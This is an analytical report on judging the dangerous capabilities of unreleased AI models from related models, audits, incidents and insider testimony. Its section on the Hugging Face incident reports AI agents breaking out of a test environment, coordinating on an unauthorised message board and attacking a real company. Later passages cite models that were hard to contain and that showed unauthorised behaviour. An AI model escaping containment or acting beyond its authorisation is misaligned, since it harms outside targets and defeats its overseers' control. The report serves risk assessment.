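Developers build flagship models to be better than the old ones, so the claim that B is no better than A is usually false. The safety argument works much better from a stronger model to a weaker one. If thorough testing finds that B cannot attack the water utility, then A probably can't either, provided A is weaker at every skill involved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies the argument only in this direction, noting that Anthropic's February risk report and METR's review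 of it cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

It also matters whether A was safe because it lacked a dangerous ability or because it was disposed not to misuse one. Anthropic has relied on disposition in its reports on sabotage, meaning harm that a model does on its own initiative. Anthropic (2025) built one such argument around Claude Opus 4 and set conditions for extending it to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. According to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*, much of Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4.6 came from the model's continuity with widely used earlier models that had shown no signs of intentional misbehaviour.

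A clean record is weaker evidence if the earlier models could not have carried out serious sabotage. A more capable successor will have opportunities they never had. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again argues from experience with prior models, but lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

A conclusion about a later model can't be more certain than the premise about the earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 considers whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its argument is that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which Anthropic had "conservatively treated" as having this capability. That is a good reason to keep the same safeguards, but as the conclusion passes from one model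 to the next, a danger that nobody could rule out can easily come to be treated as established. The card's summary says that Mythos 5.1 "has" the capability, while its discussion of the test results says only that it may.

### When one model is a fair guide to another

Philosophers of science have studied similar arguments for decades, because scientists often reason from a system they understand to one they do not. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse sorted the features of two systems into three groups. The *positive analogy* is the features they are known to share, the *negative analogy* is the features on which they are known to differ, and the *neutral analogy* is the features not yet known to be shared or different. In her main example, gas molecules move and collide like billiard balls but have no colour.

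For A and B, the positive analogy might include the developer, the basic architecture and most of the training text. The negative analogy might include B's greater compute and extra security training. The ability to attack the water utility belongs to the neutral analogy, and the regulator wants to know whether A's result justifies moving it to the positive one.

*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that two objects can share many properties without this supporting the conclusion that they share another. A and B might have the same price, tone and command of Portuguese, but none of these bears on hacking ability. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), therefore required a *prior association*, a connection in the known case between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. There must also be no strong reason to think the connection fails in the new case.

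Suppose an earlier model, A, can explain how a certain industrial controller works because its training text included the manual. An unreleased model, B, learned from the same text, so it can probably explain the controller too. B's greater compute gives no reason to doubt that the text had the same effect. Now suppose A can also take over the controller through a software flaw. That ability may come from the manual, from practice on hacking exercises or from general skill at programming. Until the regulator knows which, it can't say which similarities between A and B matter for predicting whether B can do the same.

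Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formal scheme for analogical reasoning. Norton holds that facts about the subject matter justify an analogical inference. For language models, the relevant facts are how training produces particular abilities, and researchers know these only roughly for many dangerous abilities.

An analogy too weak to justify a conclusion can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes the heuristic role of analogies, suggesting ideas worth pursuing, from their role in justifying claims. If A came close to breaking into the simulated utility, the regulator has an excellent reason to test B on the same task first, even if it knows little about how B was made.

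In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel described a more basic difficulty, which he called the *extrapolator's circle*. To rely on A's result, the regulator has to know that B is similar to A in the ways that matter for hacking. The obvious way to find out is to test B's hacking, which would make A's result unnecessary.

Steel's solution was to compare the two systems at the few stages of the process where they are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Testing it on people would be unethical, but toxicologists could compare how the livers of all three species process it. At the important stages, human livers turned out to be more like those of rats. Steel recommended comparing late stages where possible, because differences at earlier stages will usually show up there too.

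Data in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 show why the choice of stage matters for language models. Anthropic ran three of its models on two hacking tests with safeguards off. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in one of about 830 entry points to open-source programs and develop an attack from it. In the Firefox test, the model gets a set of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into an attack that copies a secret.

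| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general capability index | 160.7 | 159.5 | 162.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took control of the program | 4 times | 13 times | 17 times |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 87.2% | 90.0% | at least 98.0% |
| Firefox: complete attack | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 completed the attack in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131, even though the two models are nearly the same on the general index, the rate of finding flaws, and partial control in Firefox. That gap is large, whereas the gap between 13 and 17 cases of full control in OSS-Fuzz could easily be chance because the counts are small. Anyone who wants to use Opus 5 as a guide to Mythos 5, or A as a guide to B, should compare them on the last step before the harm, which the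 tests that are easiest to run often don't reach.

### How closely two models are related

Evaluators who know how B was made can partly avoid the circularity without testing B. Different parts of training tend to produce different abilities, so how two models are related affects which abilities are likely to carry over from one to the other.

| Cause | What it mostly affects | Which models usually share it |
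|---|---|---|
| Training text | Factual knowledge, for example of viruses or industrial equipment | Models built on one base; to a lesser degree, later generations and rivals that use the public web |
| Training compute | General ability across many tests | Models built on one base; roughly, rival flagships of the same period |
| Practice on tasks that a computer can check | Mathematics, programming and probably hacking | Late checkpoints of one run; other models only if the developer repeats the practice |
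| Training to refuse, and filters | Whether ordinary users see an ability | Often only versions of the same product |

The boundaries are blurred. Practice on programming, for instance, probably works better in a model that has already read a lot of code.

The most closely related models are *checkpoints*, versions saved during a single training run. Two late checkpoints are nearly the same, and developers often apply results from one to the other. For Mythos 5.1, participants in Anthropic's biology and chemistry exercises generally used a "helpful-only" version of an earlier checkpoint, which had not been trained to refuse requests. Anthropic called this version representative, and ran the automated tests relevant to novel biological weapons on the final model. A result from early in a run is much weaker evidence about the final model, since some abilities appear abruptly later in training.

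The next closest models share a base model but differ in later training. Their pretraining data is the same, so their knowledge should be similar, but their skill at long tasks can differ considerably, much as Zhang and colleagues saw in mathematics. Later training can also make a model worse. Anthropic suspected that some of the weaknesses its experts saw, such as overconfident plans and a lack of new ideas, were more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the final Mythos 5.1.

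That suspicion matters because Anthropic cited these weaknesses as reasons to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. If the tested version was weaker than the final one, the results make the final model look safer than it is. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion with modestly reduced confidence. That seems fair, though repeating the expert exercises on the final model would provide better evidence. If the question had been whether the model *could* help, testing a weaker version would have been harmless, because success by that version would have answered it.

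A developer may change the data, compute and training methods all at once between model generations. But general ability and widely available knowledge usually carry over, and developers rely on this to save work. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also says that it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not advance the frontier. Skipping the older tests is fairly safe because it assumes that the new model has kept an ability. Skipping the expensive studies assumes that the model has not gained a dangerous one, so that decision is only as good as the evidence that the model is not ahead of others in that particular field.

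Models from different developers are trained on the public web, have similar architectures and, if they are flagships of the same period, use roughly similar amounts of compute. Their capabilities sometimes match closely as a result. Epoch AI noted that some people had pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and *How good is Mythos?* found the two almost exactly tied in the average number of steps completed in one of AISI's simulated attacks. But people learned this by testing both models. Mythos Preview's result alone would have shown that current methods can produce such an ability, but not that OpenAI had produced it. Claude and Gemini models also tend to be strong on different tests, which is a reason for caution when inferring one developer's capabilities from another's.

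### When a successor loses an ability

The argument from "A could" to "B can" assumes that B's training has not removed the capability. This assumption fails most clearly when developers leave the relevant knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some of them filtered out text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material and about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. Unlike trained refusals, the effect of filtering was also hard to undo, and it withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

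If B's developer had filtered B's training text in this way, A's knowledge of dangerous biology would be a poor guide to B's. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use the missing information when someone puts it in the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. Whether B has lost the capability therefore depends on which tools count as suitable, and filtering may make little difference to an attacker with good reference material. Larger models may also be better at working out the missing facts from related science, and the experiment tested only models much smaller than current flagships.

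A model can score lower than its predecessor without having lost the ability being tested. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. An important cause was that the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the raw answers from running. A tester who removed the marks would have found much more of the earlier skill.

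Some recent drops are harder to interpret. CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, measures how well a model can diagnose technical problems that the company's engineers have solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at the time. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

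Anthropic's staff nevertheless found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations with the same token budget. If so, the drop reflects a change in behavior, and prompting the model to keep looking might restore its score. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so none of these differences affects its conclusion, though they could easily affect a conclusion about a model that scored closer to 85%.

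Small losses may also be artefacts of the test. Mythos 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the older version of a test of virology questions with images (0.56 against 0.59), but higher on the updated version (0.59 against 0.55). Before concluding that B has lost an ability, testers should run A and B on the same version, with enough attempts to tell a loss from noise, and give B a little further training to see whether the ability comes back.

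### METR's assessments of Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

Three assessments by METR in 2026 show how much a judgement about a new model can rely on evidence other than tests of that model. All three concern whether the model could automate AI research and development (*AI R&D*).

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's ability. The model generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. It still failed at times to follow subtle instructions, and in a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR could not establish an upper bound with these tasks, and said it would need more hard ones to do so by testing alone.

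METR nonetheless concluded that Mythos 5 was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks. To supplement the tests, it relied on trends, the known abilities of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The test results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and Anthropic's information suggested that this reading was correct. In effect, METR reasoned that Mythos Preview was some distance from full automation, that Mythos 5 was about one ordinary step further on, and that one step was not enough. The tests could have refuted this by revealing an unexpected ability, but they would have missed a model that was well ahead of the trend in ways the 38 tasks did not measure. METR acknowledged that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

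By September, the developer of Mythos 5.1 had given METR much more information about the model. METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and trends from earlier models. It also had ten business days of access to the model, with its written reasoning visible, and used three tasks of its own to supplement this evidence. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, Sunlight, the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. In the third, it assesses a set of conceptual arguments.

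Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the speedrun, which has a clear score and plenty of feedback, though METR thought that Anthropic might have trained the models specifically for such tasks. But Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level in Sunlight and on the conceptual arguments, which both require more judgement. The interviewed researcher had a similar impression.

This gave METR a better argument than one based on how far the model is along a trend. If automating AI research requires good judgement about what to try when feedback is scarce, and Mythos 5.1 lacks that judgement, then its skill at measurable tasks is not enough to automate the research. The argument's weak point is that METR had only a tentative view of how much of the research requires such judgement. A model might also make up for poor judgement by running many more experiments than a person could.

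Another source, which METR could not disclose, made it more confident about the upper bound. This may have been METR's best evidence, but readers cannot assess it and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR in turn relied largely on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. The conclusion may still be correct, but an outsider should not count METR's assessment and Anthropic's own as two independent findings, because much of the evidence behind them was the same.

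The third assessment, of Mythos 5.2, is dated 23 September but was published only at the model's release on 9 November. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of the speedrun and what Anthropic had disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. It had tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", so applying the findings to the released model also requires an inference from one checkpoint to another.

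The conclusion hardly changed from June to September, but the evidence for it did. In June, METR ran 38 hard tasks and had little internal information from the developer. For the two later models, it relied much more on such information and, in its own tests, on a few long tasks. This is probably partly because short tests no longer distinguish between the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure.

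METR was also changing the question it asked. For Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, METR (2026) tried to assess whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR couldn't answer this by comparing the model with an earlier one, because a company's pace also depends on how many copies of a model it runs and how its staff use them. METR later studied this with much more access inside Anthropic.

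Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the way Anthropic judges each new model against the last. As he describes it, the new model is moderately better, its scores go up a little, and Anthropic decides whether it has crossed a threshold. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but he doubts that the method would catch a decisive change in advance, and he wants to know what score would have triggered the threshold. The objection is a good one, because if every model may score three points more than its predecessor without causing concern, ten generations can add 30 points. Comparing each model with a fixed level, or with the last model that evaluators tested thoroughly, avoids this problem.

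### The European rule on similar models

The European Union covers this kind of comparison in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, sets out when a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a *safe reference model*. The developer makes the comparison separately for each major risk, such as cyberattack or help with biological weapons.

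The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
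- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then be close enough to the reference:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant, up-to-date and lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
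- There are no known differences in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

Developers also have to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model. Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that meets the conditions need not have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk. It may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

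An advantage of the rule is that developers infer from a stronger model to an equal or weaker one, since a new model that scores no higher than the reference is at most about as capable, at least on what the benchmarks measure. The rule also lets developers partly escape Steel's circle, because they have the new model, can run tests on it that take few resources, and know how they trained both models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that such detailed information is typically available only for models from the same provider. In practice, the rule therefore mostly excludes the weakest comparisons, those with rivals' models.

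In Hesse's terms, the search for known differences addresses the negative analogy but leaves much of the neutral analogy unresolved, because a developer won't know of a difference it hasn't looked for. The reasonable-grounds clause and the safety margin help, but neither specifies how hard the developer has to look.

Meeting Bartha's requirement of a prior association depends almost entirely on the word "relevant". The comparison is sound if the benchmarks measure the abilities that would produce the harm, but the rule does not require the developer to show that they do. Suppose a developer used Opus 5 as its reference and wanted to treat Mythos 5 as similarly safe for cyberattack. Mythos 5 scores slightly lower on the general index and within a percentage point of Opus 5 at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, so it would come close to qualifying on those two measures. The Firefox test would disqualify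 it at once, but building and running such a test takes more work than a lightweight benchmark usually does.

The requirement that the reference model be safe also has a gap. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, so the premise that A was safe may rest on little more than the absence of known problems. This matters less as those models age, because few new models will score as low. Small increases may be a more lasting problem, because a model excused from outside testing can still complete the rest of the assessment and could then apparently become the reference for the next one. Several small gains in a row might add up to a large one that no outside evaluator had examined.

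If B scores well above A on the hacking exercises, as forecast, the rule would not apply to B with A as the reference. The rule is more useful for a cheaper or smaller version of A, which the regulator had less reason to worry about.

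## What outsiders can infer from signs of unreleased models

The European rule on similar models suits developers, who can run the new model and know how they made it. If B's developer keeps B in-house, the regulator can't run it and doesn't know how it was made. But internal use of a model produces signs outside the company, such as a published proof, a hacked business, an auditor's report, worried employees or a postponed launch. The table ranks these signs by how strongly they support an inference about ability, strongest first.

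| Sign | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published result that outsiders can check | The model achieved this, with whatever help it had | Covers one task, and failures stay hidden |
| Disclosed incident | The model did this to a real target | The record is incomplete and the conditions often unclear |
| Audit with privileged access | A broad estimate of ability or of the pace of progress | Readers have to trust the auditor |
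| Staff testimony | Stronger models exist, roughly in these fields | Vague and often second-hand |
| Timing of releases | The model existed by a certain date | A delay has many possible causes |

A lower-ranked sign is sometimes more useful than one near the top. For example, a good audit may give the regulator more information about B's hacking ability than a flawless proof in number theory.

### A proof that anyone can check

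Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

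In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

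Most of the usual doubts about a test score don't apply here. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had one, and it can't have guessed its way through 250,000 pages or benefited from lenient grading. If the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, it can do even more than this. Outsiders don't have to trust Anthropic, since they can rerun the check and confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

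But Lean can't show how much Alpöge contributed, how much computation the work took or how many attempts failed. This report defines a capability as reliable success, and this is one success by a model working with an expert. A failed attempt doesn't establish a limit either. Anyone who had taken the August attempt as an upper bound on what Anthropic's models could do in mathematics would have been wrong within about three months.

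Part of the ability behind the proof probably carries over to cyberattack. Both kinds of work require long chains of dependent steps, and models can be trained heavily on both because a computer can check the results. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is also unlikely to be a poor programmer. But proving theorems doesn't involve a defender or an unfamiliar network, and Anthropic may have specialised its research version in mathematics.

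The proof is much weaker evidence about biology. Making a biological weapon requires facts that a developer may have filtered out of the training text, practical laboratory skill, and experiments that can take weeks. The proof undermines one reason for reassurance, that the model reasons too poorly to plan such work, but not the others.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that an unreleased model could attack the water utility, and that a model with this ability is three times as likely to produce such a proof as a model without it. The proof should then raise the regulator's estimate to 56%. If the ratio for a biological ability is 1.2, the proof should raise a 30% estimate only to 34%. Both ratios are invented. A regulator who already knew the model was far ahead in general ability should use smaller ratios, because the proof would be less surprising.

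### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked a real company.

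The Hugging Face incident is direct evidence of cyber ability. In the water utility case, the regulator had to infer ability from a score, one model's ability from another's, and performance in real attacks from performance in exercises. None of those inferences is needed to conclude that the models involved in the incident could get into a real company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) deals largely with misalignment in training and with safeguards during internal tests. These help explain why the attack happened, but the models would have had the same skill if a person had asked them to attack.

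The incident still doesn't give a success rate. Around 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to collaborate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If 700 agents worked separately and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.9%. These agents worked together, so this calculation doesn't strictly apply, but it shows how little a single success reveals about one agent. A well-funded attacker might be able to run hundreds of agents, while someone with an ordinary subscription might not. A water utility also runs industrial equipment that a web company doesn't have.

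Disclosed incidents are an incomplete sample. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity, going back to late May. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. A company with good monitoring and a habit of disclosure may therefore report more incidents than one with more dangerous models. This makes incident counts a poor way to compare developers, though one well-documented incident can show that a particular ability exists.

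### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is the most thorough audit of this kind so far. A small team spent eleven weeks on it between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing staff surveys and internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1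 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. It also said Anthropic may instead tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The difference matters to the regulator because the first explanation makes the acceleration smaller than it looks, while the second suggests that the all-developer figure is a poor guide to Anthropic.

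AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary omits that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. Much harmful work, such as running a long attack against people who react to it, is not well specified.

Readers can check little of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It also reported that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore learn how a competent auditor interpreted the evidence, but can't tell whether they would have agreed.

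Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's auditors also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Records can show how fast scores are rising, but an auditor still has to run the model to find out whether it can carry out a particular attack.

Outside testers who get to run a model usually have very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had for less than a week. Testers who have to use the commercial product also face request limits, which can leave them with too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result. If 40 independent runs all fail, the true success rate could still be about 7%. More time would let testers design new tests, fix faulty ones and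 repeat surprising results.

### What a faster trend does to the forecast

The earlier forecast for B started from A's index of 157 and added half a year of progress at 14 points a year, which gave 164 and a hacking score of 64%. If progress now runs at k times the old pace, B's index is

157 + 14 × k × 0.5

and each extra point still adds about 0.14 to the log-odds of solving an exercise. The table applies the range of METR's estimates.

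| Pace compared with the old trend | B's index | Predicted hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 164.0 | 64% |
| 1.1 | 164.7 | 66% |
| 1.4 | 166.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 170.3 | 81% |
| 2.9 | 177.3 | 92% |

If capabilities grew at 1.9 times the old pace of 14 points a year, a forecast based on the old curve would be 6.3 points too low after six months and 12.6 points too low after a year. An increase that used to take a year would take a little over six months, so a developer would have about half as long to prepare stronger safeguards. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic's index and the public one use different scales, and the public pace of 14 points already reflects some models from the past year.

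Refitting one straight line to all the data, old and new, only partly solves the problem, because the new line would be too shallow and would already pass below the latest models.

A forecaster also has to distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. If one model is 6 points ahead of the trend and progress then returns to normal, adding 6 points to every later forecast is enough. If the pace has nearly doubled, that correction works for about half a year, after which the forecasts fall steadily further behind. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public scores alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. He argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included, and that adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with only public data could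 therefore easily choose the wrong correction.

### From faster progress to an ability in AI research

If AI caused the acceleration, Anthropic's internal models must already help greatly with AI research, which is one of the dangerous capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

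Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much help the models must be giving. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.
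2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of only √2. Labour therefore has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

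The second step is very sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. With a weight of 0.7 on labour instead of 0.5, a two- to threefold improvement in methods requires labour to speed up only about 3 to 5 times. With a weight of 0.3, labour has to speed up 10 to 39 times. Outsiders don't know the right weight, so the calculation supports the claim that the models help much more than the headline figure suggests, but it doesn't support any particular number.

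Cotra points out that Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, close to the estimate of 10. This agreement supports the estimate, though probably only weakly, because people are bad at estimating such gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR also doubted the size of these reported gains. The figure of 12 could be far too high if staff were thinking about the tasks on which AI helps most.

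### What release dates leave mixed together

A forecaster who predicts a model's capabilities from its release date is using the date as a proxy for training compute, training methods, compute used while answering, and practice on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. All of these have changed over time, and the trend shows their combined effect. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that they will keep changing together.

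Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. On these three, the scores of reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But developers began using more computation to produce answers, more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and written reasoning within the same few months, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

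The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have probably not trained them for. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. Still, the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so the result fits the suspicion that part of the acceleration comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

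Suppose that 5 of the 14 points a year come from compute, 4 from generally better methods and 5 from practice on checkable tasks. All 14 might count towards hacking, because developers can give models practice at it, but perhaps only 9 would count towards laboratory biology. A forecaster who used the full 14 for both would overestimate progress in biology by more than half. A forecaster could also underestimate it, if B's developer has started to train hard on biology and the old trend includes no such practice.

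Separating the causes would require training models that differ in only one of them, which developers can do with small models. Outsiders can at least compare models from the same family, or look for tests that developers have not trained for. They should be suspicious if progress on those tests differs from progress on tests that developers have trained for.

### Testimony from inside the companies

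*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

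How much two dozen sources strengthen a claim depends on how each of them learned about it. Suppose one source's report doubles the odds that the claim is true. If all 24 sources had run their own tests, their reports would together multiply the odds by about 17 million. If they had all heard about the same two tests, their reports would multiply the odds by only about four. Readers can't tell from the article which case is closer to the truth.

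The companies' replies, as Mills quotes them, are informative mainly because neither company denied that stronger internal models existed. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

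The Riemann proof and METR's internal data also support that part of the report, and the Hugging Face incident makes the claims about containment more credible. But "far more powerful" has no unit, so the regulator can't convert it into index points. Whether a model is safe to release depends on its safeguards and behaviour as well as its abilities, so employees could be right to fear a model that is no better than the public one at attacking a utility.

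Figures about employees' output are more precise but not much easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain for an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that this meant employees were working as if they were four times faster at everything.

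### What a delay can mean

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ortutay reports that the company described leaps in the model's ability to complete tasks, but had to weigh these against unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders learn most from OpenAI's explanation, because a delay alone could equally reflect a shortage of computing power, an unfinished product or a rival's launch date.

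Dates are better evidence of how far public models lag behind internal ones. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 was ready on 23 September, 47 days before the model's release, so Anthropic had at least an early version by then. At a pace of 14 index points a year, 47 days of progress is about 1.8 points, or 3.6 at double that pace. These figures are minimums because Anthropic may have had a stronger model that it was not planning to release.

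The timing of an announcement can also depend on one person. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that Alpöge called the timing of his announcement "horrible" but could not bear to wait any longer. Outsiders who dated the ability from the announcement would have based their estimate partly on how long he was willing to wait.

### Who decides what outsiders see

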